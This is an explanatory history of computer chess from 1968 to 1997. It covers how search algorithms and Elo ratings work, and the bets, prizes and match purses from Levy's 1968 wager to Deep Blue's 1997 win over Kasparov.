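# Computer chess from 1968 to 1997: prizes, milestones and the pace of progress

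## How chess programs work and how their strength is measured

In the 1940s, engineers and mathematicians began trying in earnest to make machines play chess well. In 1968 the chess player David Levy made a private bet that no program would beat him within ten years. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat the machine Deep Thought, and in 1997 he lost a six-game match to its successor, IBM's Deep Blue. Chess players already rated one another by their results, and a program could earn a rating in the same way, so those three decades left a long numerical record of machines improving at one narrow skill.

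In 1949 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, laid out the basic design for how a chess program picks a move. Half a century later Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, wrote that both chess programs and chess machines still followed it.

### Choosing a move

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a procedure that starts by listing the legal moves. The program makes the first move on an internal copy of the board, lists the opponent's replies, makes the first of those, and continues to a chosen depth, then backs up and tries the alternatives. This produces a tree whose nodes are positions and whose branches are moves. Programmers measure its depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) traces the word to Arthur Samuel's work on checkers. Chess players often use "move" for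 a move by each side, so Shannon's "three moves deep" means six plies.

In principle the program could follow every line to checkmate or a draw and so play perfectly. Shannon put the number of lines from the opening position at about 10^120, which would take more than 10^90 years to search at one line per microsecond. The search therefore has to stop before the game is over, and a formula called the evaluation function has to estimate who stands better. Shannon's illustrative version gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, subtracted half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The program computes this total for each side and subtracts Black's from White's. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop (+2), one more isolated pawn than Black (−0.5) and five more legal moves (+0.5), the position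 scores +2.

In the last step, the program carries the scores back up the tree. Shannon drew a small example in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, making nine end positions. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each White move is worth only the minimum of its three replies. Those minima are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move, which has the highest. In a deeper tree, the program alternates between taking the minimum and the maximum at each level, which is why the method is called minimax.

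In any program, a material count is unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after White has taken a queen and just before Black retakes, the score is wrong by nine points. Shannon recognized this problem, and later programs addressed it with a quiescence search, a short extra search, mostly of captures, that continues until the position is quiet. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played about as well as one that searched four plies deeper without it. The quiescence search multiplied the number of positions by only two to four, while four more plies could multiply it by up to a thousand.

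If a loss is unavoidable but a few delaying moves can push it past the depth limit, the program will score the delay as if it had prevented the loss. Marsland gives a position in which an eight-ply search could sacrifice four pawns, one after another, to "save" a queen that is lost anyway. Programmers call this the horizon effect, and it is one reason they valued extra depth so much.

### Skipping branches without risk

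Minimax as described examines every position in the tree, and most of that work is unnecessary. In Shannon's nine-position tree, suppose the program has found that White's first move is worth +1. The first Black reply it tries to the second move scores −7, so that move is worth at most −7 to White, whatever the other two replies score. White can already get +1, so the program can reject the second move without examining those replies. If the first reply to the third move scores −6, the program can reject that move in the same way. It has then examined five of the nine positions and chosen the same move that full minimax would choose.

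This method is called alpha-beta search, after two bounds that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the score that the side to move has already secured, and beta is the score that the opponent can hold it to. The program abandons any branch that falls outside these bounds. Shannon's paper did not contain the idea. In a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha Beta* page, John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, later remarked that it "characterizes human play" but that early chess programmers, including Shannon and Alan Turing, had missed it. By 1958 researchers knew that some pruning of this kind was possible.

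How much it saves depends on luck in the order of moves, or on skill. Had the program tried White's worst move first, and Black's worst replies first, it would have had to look at all nine positions. At the other extreme, Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that if the best move comes first at every node, a tree with W moves per position and a depth of D plies requires only

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

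end positions, where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and down. For Shannon's tree that is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, which gives these figures:

| Depth in plies | All end positions | Fewest possible with alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |

Each further ply multiplies the work by 35 in the middle column and by an average of about 5.9, the square root of 35, in the right-hand column. At its best, alpha-beta therefore searches twice as deep for the same effort. Programs could not reach this minimum exactly, because they would have had to know the best move before searching, but good ones came close. Hsu's rule of thumb for Deep Blue, a thousandfold increase in positions for every four plies, works out to a factor of 5.6 per ply.

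Chess programmers put much of their effort into move ordering. Programs tried captures first, then moves that had refuted something elsewhere in the tree. They stored positions they had already searched in a transposition table, so they didn't have to search a position again when a different order of moves led to it. They also searched to one ply, then two, then three, using each pass to order the moves for the next. In Marsland's tests, the repeated passes added only about 5 percent to the time even without the tables, and with all the aids the search came near the theoretical minimum at odd depths.

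A machine six times faster can search about one ply deeper, and one a thousand times faster can search not quite four plies deeper. Steady gains in depth therefore required computing speed to grow exponentially, or programmers to find equivalent savings in computation.

### Full-width and selective search

Shannon did not think that examining every line of play was the way to play well. He called this exhaustive method type A and calculated that looking ahead three moves by each side would take about 10^9 evaluations. At one microsecond per evaluation, which he thought very optimistic, the machine would need more than 16 minutes per move, or 10 hours for its half of a 40-move game. People clearly did not search this way. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while studying positions, and in the case Shannon reproduced, the master considered 44 positions.

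Shannon's type B strategy added two things to type A. A stability test would let the program follow forcing lines until the position settled, going at least two moves deep and never more than about ten. A second function would determine which moves were worth exploring, rating checks, captures and attacks highly and applying stricter standards deeper in the tree. The usual modern terms are full-width search for type A and selective search for type B.

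The problem with type B is the second function, which Shannon warned must not discard moves that merely look bad, since a move that leaves a piece to be taken is often very strong. A test fast enough to run at every node will sometimes make that mistake, and a single mistake near the root of the tree can lose the game. David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote the leading program of the 1970s, saw this as the major design problem of selective search, and Marsland concluded in 1986 that such pruning was generally unreliable and best avoided. Alpha-beta carries no such risk, because the branches it drops provably cannot change the choice of move, so a full-width program that uses it still counts as full-width.

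Alpha-beta also removes much of Shannon's objection that type A searches take too long. With his figures of 30 moves per position and a microsecond each, the six-ply search falls from 16 minutes to about a twentieth of a second if the moves are perfectly ordered. Even so, most programmers stayed with type B until the 1970s, when, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, faster hardware and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. The two types were never entirely separate, and by the mid-1980s the typical program examined every move in the first few plies, searched selectively below that, and finished with captures.

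### What a rating means

Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess federations use, and the US Chess Federation (USCF) adopted it in 1960. Its central quantity is the expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. In the form now standard, a player rated D points above an opponent has

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

When D = 100, the power of ten is 0.56 and the stronger player's expected score is 0.64 points per game. These values are 0.32 and 0.76 when D = 200, and 0.1 and 0.91 when D = 400. A player rated 400 points lower should therefore still average one point every eleven games, although Prost (2012), in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, describes a 400-point advantage as a certain win.

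After each game, the federation changes a player's rating in proportion to the difference between the player's actual and expected scores. In an example from Lichess, an online chess server, a player rated 1683 with an expected score of 0.43 wins, which counts as a score of 1. The difference, 0.57, is multiplied by 24 and rounded, so the rating rises by 14 points.

Programs often played too few rated games for their ratings to settle, so their builders quoted performance ratings instead. A performance rating is the rating at which a player's expected score would equal the score actually made. *US Chess Ratings Workshop* (Glickman, 2024) gives the example of an imaginary player who scores 3 out of 5 against opponents averaging 1800, for a performance rating of 1873. Over eight tournaments, the same player's performance ratings range from 1520 to 1946. Scatter of this size is normal. Between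 equal opponents who never draw, chance alone gives a standard error of roughly 155 points over five games and 70 over 25; draws make it somewhat smaller. A program's best weekend is therefore poor evidence of its strength, especially if someone picked it out afterwards. A perfect score gives no finite performance rating, because the expected score in the formula never reaches 1.

An average club player is rated near 1500. In the years up to 1997, a master was rated very roughly 2200, an international master 2400 and a grandmaster 2500, while Kasparov reached 2851 at his peak in 1999. A rating does not by itself confer a title. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) says only that players who attain USCF 2500, the mark one computer-chess prize used for grandmaster level, may "reasonably aspire" to become grandmasters.

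### Why ratings from different lists do not line up

The formula uses only the difference D, so adding 300 points to the ratings of all players in a federation would not change any prediction for games between those players. The absolute level of a rating is therefore a convention of the pool, the set of players whose games fix the scale. If two pools play few games against each other, equally strong players can have quite different ratings in each.

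Three rating pools matter for computer chess. The USCF rated American tournament players and the programs that entered American events. The world federation, FIDE, rated international play and awarded the grandmaster and international master titles. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's SSDF list, begun in 1984, is based on games between programs on standard hardware. The differences between SSDF ratings, as well as the list's zero point, may not carry over to a human scale, because a program can gain points by exploiting another program's particular weaknesses, which may be of little use against people.

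USCF and FIDE ratings can be converted because many people hold both. Under the formula Glickman presented in 2024, a USCF rating equals 20 + 1.02 × FIDE for players above 2000 FIDE. A FIDE rating of 2500 therefore corresponds to a USCF rating of 2570, and a USCF rating of 2500 corresponds to a FIDE rating of about 2430, which is nearer to international master level than to grandmaster level. Deep Thought's celebrated 1988 performance of 2650-plus was on the USCF scale, and by this formula it would be about 2580 on the FIDE scale.

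That is only a rough guide to the 1980s, because the rating scales change over time. Glickman's committee tracks established players aged 35 to 45 and tries to hold their average rating near its 1997 level, and in 2024 it was still finding deflation. In March of that year, FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by two-fifths of the distance to 2000, so a 1200 player became a 1520 player. A gap of 60 or 70 points today could well have been larger or smaller when Deep Thought played. USCF ratings from those years were probably higher than their FIDE equivalents, but the difference is not known precisely, so it is safer not to apply a fixed correction and plot them on the same axis as FIDE ratings.

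### Programs by the mid-1960s

The first programs were weak by these measures. UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a set of course notes, calls the play of Turing's hand-simulated program of 1951 "aimless". A full-width program at Los Alamos beat weak players, but on a six-by-six board. Alex Bernstein's selective program for the IBM 704, which played the full game in the late 1950s, took eight minutes to search four plies and played like a passable amateur. In the mid-1960s a program that Alan Kotok and fellow students had written at MIT, with McCarthy's backing, lost a match to one from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. None of these programs could challenge a serious tournament player. MIT's next program, Mac Hack, was the first to play better than most casual players.

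## Bets, prizes and match purses, 1968 to 1997

In the summer of 1968, visitors to a computing conference in Edinburgh could play against Alan Kotok's chess program, which had lost to a program from Moscow. David Levy, the Scottish champion, beat Kotok's program fairly easily. A few weeks later, at a party during a workshop on machine intelligence, he bet £500 that no program would beat him within ten years.

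From 1968 to 1997, people put money on computer chess through bets, prizes and match purses. In a bet, each side risks its own money on a disputed outcome. Entrants for a prize risk no money, and the donor pays only if one of them meets the donor's conditions. A match purse is a fee for playing, with a larger share for the winner. Because the terms differ, the sums, which rose from £500 to $1.1 million, are not directly comparable.

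### Levy's bets

At a party given by Donald Michie, who ran the department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh University, John McCarthy lost a game of chess to David Levy and said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet him £500 that none would. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), recorded in 2005, Levy recalled that he was earning £895 a year at the time and that £500 was "a figure I plucked out of the air". He did not expect McCarthy to accept. McCarthy called across to Michie, who asked for half the bet, and they shook hands. Levy would win if no program had defeated him by the end of August 1978.

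The stake grew as Levy met more people who disagreed with him. About a year later Seymour Papert, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, said a program would beat Levy within five years. Levy thought that limit would be unfair to Papert, so Papert bet £250 on ten years instead. Ed Kozdrowicki, co-author of the chess program COKO, added another £250 in the early 1970s. Around 1974 Michie raised his own share from £250 to £500, with a side bet that Michie would have helped to develop the program that beat Levy. This brought the total to £1,250.

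*The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes the original £500 as "then worth $1,250", a figure easily confused with the whole stake of £1,250 six years later. The dollar figure is a little high, since £500 was worth $1,200 at the official rate of $2.40 to the pound. British prices roughly tripled between 1968 and 1978, so the £1,250 bought less when it fell due than £500 had bought at the start.

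Levy had described the first stake in print by 1982. The account of the later additions relies on his memory in 2005, when he was unsure of some dates. Nobody wrote down the terms. Levy lost one game to a program in the 1978 match that settled the bet, but he still won it, so the parties evidently understood "defeated" to mean losing a match.

Levy won that match in Toronto. McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid up but Kozdrowicki didn't, so Levy received £1,000 of the £1,250. The Canadian National Exhibition, the fair that staged the match, also paid Levy and the opposing programmers, David Slate and Larry Atkin, fees that did not depend on who won.

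Soon afterwards Dan McCracken, a well-known author of programming textbooks, suggested to Levy that he wouldn't make such a bet again. Levy thought he could keep beating computers for another five years, and they bet $1,000 on it in 1979. Levy won that bet too, by beating Cray Blitz, then the world computer champion, in 1984.

### The Omni offer

Levy also offered $1,000 to the first programmer or team to win a match against him, and persuaded *Omni*, a popular science magazine, to add $4,000. The offer was to stand for as long as he lived. It was a prize rather than another bet, because he could not gain anything from it by winning.

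The date of the offer is uncertain. In the Computer History Museum interview, Levy placed it after the Cray Blitz match. He did not expect to lose for a while, but programs were making serious progress and he did not want to bet again. He also thought it unfair to take the target away. But he connected the offer with Christopher Evans, an *Omni* editor who had interviewed him around the time of the 1978 match. Evans died in 1979, so the offer may well be five years older than Levy remembered.

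Nobody came close to collecting the money until the Deep Thought team won it in London at the end of 1989. Michie arranged the match. Levy lost all four games, as he had predicted.

### The Fredkin Prize

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, set up his prize at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980 to encourage research on computer chess. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence's *Program & Exhibit Guide* (1997), which announced the last award, describes three tiers: $5,000 for the first machine to reach master level, $10,000 for an intermediate level, and $100,000 for the first to beat the world champion.

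The first Fredkin award went to Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories in 1983 for their machine Belle. Some writers date it to 1981, which seems to come from a sentence like AAAI's, which says that two scientists "in 1981 developed the first chess machine to achieve master status". That sentence gives 1981 as the year of the machine, and the Chess Programming Wiki puts Belle's master title in 1983. A photograph, the Computer History Museum's *Thompson and Condon receiving Fredkin prize* (1983), shows Thompson with the plaque at that year's world computer championship in New York. In *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery*, a message from January 1984, Amarel (1984) says that the two men had received the $5,000 "recently".

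AAAI described the condition for the second award as international master status, while Time described it as a grandmaster rating. Feng-hsiung Hsu was more exact when he claimed the money for the Deep Thought team on 17 December 1988, in a message to the AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter. He wrote that the winner had to be the first chess computer to perform at over 2500 for 25 consecutive games, and gave Deep Thought's performance as about 2660 on the USCF scale.

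Hsu estimated that USCF ratings ran 70 to 100 points above FIDE ratings, at least as large a gap as Glickman's later formula gives. Fredkin's condition didn't mention either title, but by either measure AAAI's label fits the level of play the rule required, while *Time*'s fits the level the machine reached.

The rule was somewhat lenient. A team could claim the prize on its best run of 25 consecutive games, and because Deep Thought had played 42 rated games, its team had 18 overlapping runs to choose from. Chance moves a performance rating by about 70 points over 25 games, so a machine whose true level was 2430 could have qualified on a good run. Deep Thought exceeded the required rating by 160 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation for its result.

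The team had met the condition by the end of November 1988, but the USCF had not yet certified the results when Hsu wrote. That probably explains why AAAI dates the award to 1988 and the Chess Programming Wiki dates it to 1989. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner, 1989) reported the win in June 1989. The $10,000 went to five graduate students at Carnegie Mellon: Hsu, Thomas Anantharaman, Mike Browne, Murray Campbell and Andreas Nowatzyk.

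Only the $100,000 prize remained. *Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997), in *Science News*, described the condition as defeating a world champion "in a regulation match". Deep Blue therefore earned nothing for winning a single game against Kasparov in 1996, but won the full sum by beating him in a match in May 1997. AAAI scheduled the presentation for 29 July 1997, at its conference in Providence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*, Hsu, Campbell and A. Joseph Hoane split the money, and none went to IBM.

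### The Kasparov purses

The 1996 match began with an inquiry from IBM. Monty Newborn, a computer scientist at McGill University who organized computer chess tournaments, passed it to Levy, who took it to Kasparov's agent. They agreed by fax on a contract of three or four pages. Kasparov and IBM signed it in 1995, as did the International Computer Chess Association and the Association for Computing Machinery, which hosted the match.

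*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) gives the prize fund for the 1996 match as $500,000. The split is less certain. Newborn, who interviewed Levy for the museum, recalled $400,000 for the winner and $100,000 for the loser, and thought Kasparov had first asked for all or nothing. Levy had drafted the contract but could not remember the figures. For the 1997 rematch, Schaeffer and Plaat report a fund of $1.1 million with $700,000 for the winner, which leaves $400,000 for the loser.

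If those figures are right, Kasparov received $400,000 for winning in 1996 and $400,000 for losing in 1997. The $600,000 increase in the purse was split equally between the winner's and loser's shares, so each side was guaranteed $300,000 more, and the difference between winning and losing stayed at $300,000.

IBM both sponsored these matches and competed in them with its own machine. To the extent that it funded the purse, its machine's winnings stayed within the company, and its net spending on prizes was Kasparov's share.

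### The sums in one table

The last column converts each sum from the year it was won to 2025 dollars, using annual averages of the US Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U), and rounds it to two significant figures. Levy's bet was in pounds, converted here at the average 1978 exchange rate of about $1.92 to the pound.

| Stake | Offered | Won | Condition | Nominal sum | 2025 dollars |
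|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet: Levy against McCarthy, Michie, Papert and Kozdrowicki | 1968; raised until about 1974 | 1978, by Levy | No program beats Levy by the end of August 1978 | £500, rising to £1,250 | $12,000 |
| Bet: Levy against McCracken | 1979 | 1984, by Levy | No program beats Levy for five more years | $1,000 | $3,100 |
| Prize: Levy and *Omni* | Between about 1979 and 1984 | 1989, by the Deep Thought team | First to win a match against Levy | $5,000 | $13,000 |
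| Prize: Fredkin, master level | 1980 | 1983, by Thompson and Condon | First machine to reach a master rating | $5,000 | $16,000 |
| Prize: Fredkin, intermediate | 1980 | 1988, by the Deep Thought team | First to perform above 2500 (USCF) over 25 consecutive games | $10,000 | $27,000 |
| Prize: Fredkin, world champion | 1980 | 1997, by Hsu, Campbell and Hoane | First to beat the world champion in a regulation match | $100,000 | $200,000 |
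| Purse: first Deep Blue match | 1995 | 1996, by Kasparov | Six games; $400,000 to the winner, $100,000 to the loser | $500,000 | $1.0 million |
| Purse: second Deep Blue match | After the 1996 match | 1997, by Deep Blue | Six games; $700,000 to the winner, $400,000 to the loser | $1.1 million | $2.2 million |

The choice of year matters most for the largest Fredkin award. Its $100,000 was worth about $390,000 in 2025 money when Fredkin announced it in 1980, but inflation had halved that value by the time anyone won it.

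### Who paid for the work

The $100,000 prize probably did not draw researchers into computer chess for the money. Thompson and Condon were already Bell Labs researchers, and an equal split of their award would have given them $2,500 each. An equal split of the intermediate award would have given each Deep Thought student $2,000.

Full budgets for these projects are hard to find, but staffing gives a lower bound on Deep Blue's cost. Hsu and Campbell had been working toward a rematch since Kasparov beat Deep Thought in 1989. If chess was their main job for those seven and a half years, they put in 15 years of labor between them, and the prize comes to less than $7,000 per year of labor. This estimate leaves out the three other team members whom Schaeffer and Plaat list, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, whom IBM hired full-time from August 1996, and the hardware, a 32-node computer with 512 chess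 chips. IBM had paid for all this before the prize money arrived.

Hardware had long cost far more than any prize. Levy put the price of the Amdahl mainframe on which Tony Marsland ran his program at about $10 million, a hundred times Fredkin's top award. A chess programmer needed only some hours on such a machine, so the project itself did not cost $10 million, but somebody had to lend those hours.

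The timing also gives little reason to credit the prize for the progress. At the 1997 ceremony, AAAI also planned to give medals to researchers whose earlier work had led to Deep Blue. Two of the programs it named, Mac Hack and Chess 4.7 (by Slate and Atkin), were older than the Fredkin Prize. A third, Carnegie Mellon's Hitech, came later and won none of the three awards. Much of the work AAAI was honoring had therefore won no Fredkin money.

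Levy instead attributed the steady improvement mainly to the exchange of ideas at the annual tournament for programs that the Association for Computing Machinery ran from 1970. He noticed that programmers talked during games and between rounds, and went home knowing their rivals' methods. Newborn similarly told Peterson that good ideas passed from one generation of programs to the next and bad ones disappeared. Both men helped to run the tournaments and may have been partial to them, but the tournaments were already ten years old when Fredkin offered his money.

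Chess programs also had a commercial market. Texas Instruments hired Levy in 1977 to help write one for a home computer, after someone there read an interview in which he said he would like such work. He used the money from that job to start a software business, and by his own count developed about a hundred programs for manufacturers of chess computers. He thought the 1968 bet had been very good for his career, and the publicity must have been worth far more to him than the £1,000 he collected.

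The prizes may still have had some effect. Hsu claimed the intermediate award about three weeks after the tournament that met its condition, before the USCF had certified the games, so his team was certainly paying attention to the condition. It also gave builders a reason to play many rated games against people, which might otherwise have seemed a slow way to test a machine. They could not have been playing for tournament winnings, since Deep Thought tied for first in an event with a $130,000 prize fund and, as a computer, was not eligible for any of it. Carnegie Mellon, where Fredkin had placed the prize, produced Hitech and Deep Thought, and two of the three men who shared the $100,000 had been students there. But the university was a center of artificial intelligence research anyway, so it is hard to say how much the prize contributed.

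Michie's side bet is the only case where someone clearly staked money while planning to work on a chess program himself. He raised his share because he expected to lead or join a programming team and thought he had ideas that would beat Levy, but no program of his ever competed for the money.

Prizes and competitions may have influenced the kind of work people did more than the amount. Levy's opponents and Fredkin both rewarded a result and left the method open. A programmer who wanted to win next year's tournament had much more reason to make the search faster than to study how a master sees a position. When McCarthy sent his check in 1978, he wrote that he didn't mind losing the bet, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy and all the real progress had come from brute-force search. The *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), an outline for a conference session, listed a talk by Jonathan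 Schaeffer on areas of computer chess research neglected because of a "competitive/engineering approach".

### Why the sums rose

The purse more than doubled between Kasparov's 1996 and 1997 matches, even though the machine was stronger in 1997 and its task had, if anything, become easier. The comparison is fairly clean because the champion and number of games were the same and the conditions were similar. It suggests that prize money did not follow difficulty.

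The event had become more valuable to its sponsor. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, IBM claimed over $250 million of "free favorable advertising" from the 1996 match, 500 times the purse. A company's estimate of its own publicity is likely to be generous, but even a hundredth of that, $2.5 million, would exceed both purses together. IBM planned for 90 journalists at the rematch and eventually accredited more than 300. Ticket sales could not have supported such a purse, because the auditorium held 500 people at $25 a game, or at most $75,000 for all six games.

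Kasparov's pay also raised the price of a match. Levy said that a match was work for Kasparov, who had to give up time and train for it, and that he expected to be paid like any professional at the top of his field. A purse has to cover the value of the human player's time, which depends on his fame and on what other sponsors will offer. It would be just as high if the machine had no chance of winning, provided that people still wanted to watch.

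Fredkin's three awards are better evidence about difficulty, because one donor set all three amounts at the same time. The awards increase with difficulty, and machines met the conditions in the expected order, but the amounts aren't proportional to the rating gains required. Going from a master's 2200 to 2500 is a gain of 300 points. Hsu put Kasparov's level in 1988 at 2830 to 2860 on the USCF scale, about 350 points above 2500. Fredkin offered ten times as much for beating the champion as for passing 2500. Points may be harder to gain near the top, but much of the premium must reflect the fame of the title.

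The 1997 win earned $100,000 from the Fredkin Prize and $700,000 from the match purse, so the size of an award is a poor guide to the difficulty of the task. The sums in Levy's bets are an even poorer guide, since £500 was a lot of money to a man earning £895 a year. Later stakes were larger mainly because they were put up by a magazine, a wealthy donor and then a computer company, rather than by a few academics betting from their salaries.

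Chess also suited donors because it was easy to judge. A donor could name a rating or an opponent and rely on the chess federations' ordinary rules for most other details. By contrast, the Fredkin Foundation's prize for a mathematical discovery by computer, on offer by January 1984, needed rules of its own. Amarel lists a dozen mathematicians and computer scientists, including McCarthy, who were to work them out.

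## Programs against human players, 1967 to 1984

In 1967 Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and good chess player, began entering his program Mac Hack in chess tournaments. It played opponents with federation ratings, and both sides were on the clock. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Mac Hack* lists it as the first program to play in human tournaments and the first to receive a rating.

Greenblatt wrote Mac Hack in 1966 and 1967 with help from Donald Eastlake. It ran on a PDP-6, a computer with 16K of memory, and examined about ten positions a second. At that speed a program has to be selective, so Greenblatt put much of his chess knowledge into a routine that picked out plausible moves. Mac Hack was also the first chess program with a transposition table.

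The US federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide: E from 1000, D from 1200, C from 1400, B from 1600 and A from 1800, with experts from 2000 and masters from 2200. Krakauer remembers seeing Mac Hack's certificate from the federation, and thinks the program started in Class E and rose quickly as Greenblatt improved it. In 1967 it beat a player rated 1510 in the Massachusetts championship, the first tournament game a computer won against a person. The Computer History Museum's *Greenblatt, Richard oral history* (2005) gives its rating that year as 1400, the level of a good high-school player. By the end of 1968 its rating was 1529, about the federation's average.

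Over the next five years programs made almost no progress against human players. From 1970 they also played one another in the annual tournament of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). David Slate, Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen, graduate students at Northwestern University, won the first tournament with Chess 3.0, which ran on a Control Data 6400. According to *CHESS x.x Chess Program* (Wall, 2020), it won all three of its games in a field of six, and versions 3.5 and 3.6 did the same in fields of eight in 1971 and 1972. A program can win such a tournament every year without getting stronger if its rivals don't improve either.

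### The move to full-width search in 1973

Up to version 3.6, Chess chose its moves much as Mac Hack did. At each position a plausible-move generator scored the legal moves by rules of thumb, and the program searched only those that scored highest. The generator contained most of the program's chess knowledge, but it could discard a good move, as Shannon had warned.

Gorlen left in 1970. In 1973 Slate and Atkin rewrote the program as Chess 4.0 and dropped the generator. In an explanation reproduced in Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, they said the generator had sounded plausible and differed little from what other programmers used, but "we had built up profound dissatisfactions with it over the years". A suggestion from Peter Frey, a psychologist at Northwestern, set them thinking, and they switched to full-width search, "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". Wall adds that they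 wanted to use the speed and capacity of newer computers.

A full-width search of five plies always finds a threat two plies away, but a selective search of six plies can miss it if the move generator has discarded the threatening move. Ordinary tournament players lose many games by overlooking such short-range threats, so they find it hard to beat a program that never does, even one that evaluates positions poorly. Full-width search also made better use of new hardware, because extra speed lets a selective program look deeper into the moves it has kept but doesn't restore a good move it has discarded.

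The new method did not improve Northwestern's results at once. Chess 4.0 won the 1973 ACM tournament with three wins and a draw, the first time Northwestern had dropped even half a point. In 1974 it finished second to Ribbit, from the University of Waterloo, at the ACM tournament, and second again at the first world computer championship in Stockholm, which the Moscow program Kaissa won. Kaissa's team played by telephone, and one rival worried that a grandmaster might be sitting beside the computer. Levy recalled in his Computer History Museum interview that he arranged for a British employee of ICL, which had built the machine, to watch it in Moscow during the games.

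Programs did not immediately get much better against human players either. Douglas (1978), in *Chess 4.7 versus David Levy*, writes that Chess 4.0 was rated above the average American tournament player in 1973 and 1974. Mac Hack had been at about the average in 1968.

### Chess 4.5 in human tournaments

The program improved sharply when it moved to a faster computer. In October 1975 Slate and Atkin ran Chess 4.4 on Control Data's Cyber 175, a supercomputer, and Newborn reported that it beat all four of its opponents in that year's ACM tournament. In July 1976 they entered version 4.5 in the Class B section of the Paul Masson tournament in California. It won all five games against opponents rated from 1693 to 1784, which surprised them as much as anyone. On the Cyber 175 it examined fewer than 1,500 positions a second.

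A performance rating cannot be calculated from a perfect score, but the score makes some ratings more likely than others. If there are no draws, a player rated about 1740, the same as the opponents, would win all five games about 3 times in 100, and a player rated 2000 would do so about 36 times in 100. Chess 4.5 was therefore probably a good deal stronger than Class B, though five games are too few to tell by how much.

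In February 1977 the program won the Minnesota Open outright, ahead of players just below master strength. It won five games, one of them against Charles Fenner, an expert rated 2016. Accounts disagree on whether it also lost one and whether the version was 4.5 or 4.6. It was probably 4.5, since Levy played a match against that version two months later. The result raised its rating to about expert level.

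That August, sixteen programs from eight countries met in Toronto for the second world computer championship. Chess 4.6, now running on a Cyber 176, finished first, and Kaissa tied for second with Duchess, a program from Duke University. Chess 4.6 then beat Kaissa in an exhibition game, which Marsland took as a sign that Chess had been developed and tested far more than Kaissa since 1974. The best programs were still "no match for masters", according to Sports Illustrated's *Lets go big beige machine* (1977).

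In April 1978 Chess 4.6 won all five of its games at the Twin Cities Open in Minneapolis. By that summer Chess 4.7 had a rating of 2030 from 31 tournament games. The standard error over that many games is about 60 points, so this rating is much more reliable than one from any single event. It was about 500 points above Mac Hack's level of 1968, and nearly all of that gain came after 1973. But the search method, the evaluation function, the opening library and the computer had all changed in those years, and tournament results cannot separate their effects.

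Douglas also gives it a performance rating of 2450 at speed chess, over 400 points higher than its rating at normal speed. People overlook more when they have less time. The program searches less deeply, but it still checks every move within its depth.

### Levy's matches of 1977 and 1978

The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as writing that no program before 1977 was good enough to make a formal challenge match worthwhile. Chess 4.5 had already beaten him at blitz, a fast form of chess, when they played a match at normal tournament speed at Carnegie Mellon in April 1977. The match was scheduled for two games, but Levy won the first and could no longer lose, so they didn't play the second.

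In December 1977 Levy beat Kaissa, needing only one of the two planned games. When Newborn asked him about the match in 2005, Levy did not remember playing it, but Douglas, writing a year after the event, lists Kaissa and Duchess among the programs Levy had beaten. In August 1978 Levy beat Mac Hack at MIT. He recalled that one game was again enough, but according to other accounts he won both games.

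The deciding match, against Chess 4.7, ran from 26 August to 4 September 1978 at the Canadian National Exhibition. Levy played in a glass booth, and a telephone line carried the moves to and from a Cyber 176 computer in Minnesota. He needed three points from the six scheduled games to win his bet. Douglas, who helped set up the link for Control Data, writes that the experts there expected Levy to need only three games.

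Levy nearly lost the first game. On his twelfth move he thought for 510 seconds before advancing a pawn, and the program, which kept calculating during his time, found a knight sacrifice that won material. Levy said afterwards that he would have resigned at once if a human master had played the sacrifice against him. He played on because he expected to outmaneuver the machine in the endgame, and drew after 64 moves. He then won the second and third games without much trouble.

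With 2½ points from three games, Levy needed only a draw from the fourth, but he chose the Greco Counter Gambit, a risky opening in which Black offers a pawn on the second move. He had decided on it only hours before, while playing Josef Smolij, a Toronto street player who later complained that his gambit was for use against people. Chess 4.7 took the pawn, kept Levy's king in the center and met his attack by exchanging pieces. The masters in the audience thought the program was about to lose material, but on move 48 it played a bishop check that they had missed. Levy resigned after 56 moves, and Douglas called the game the first computer win over a master at tournament level.

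Levy won the fifth game and the match, 3½–1½. Some accounts give the score as 4½–1½, which would require six games, but Levy confirmed to Newborn in the Computer History Museum interview that they had not played the sixth game and that the score was 3½–1½. The moves of all five games, in Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*, also give 3½–1½.

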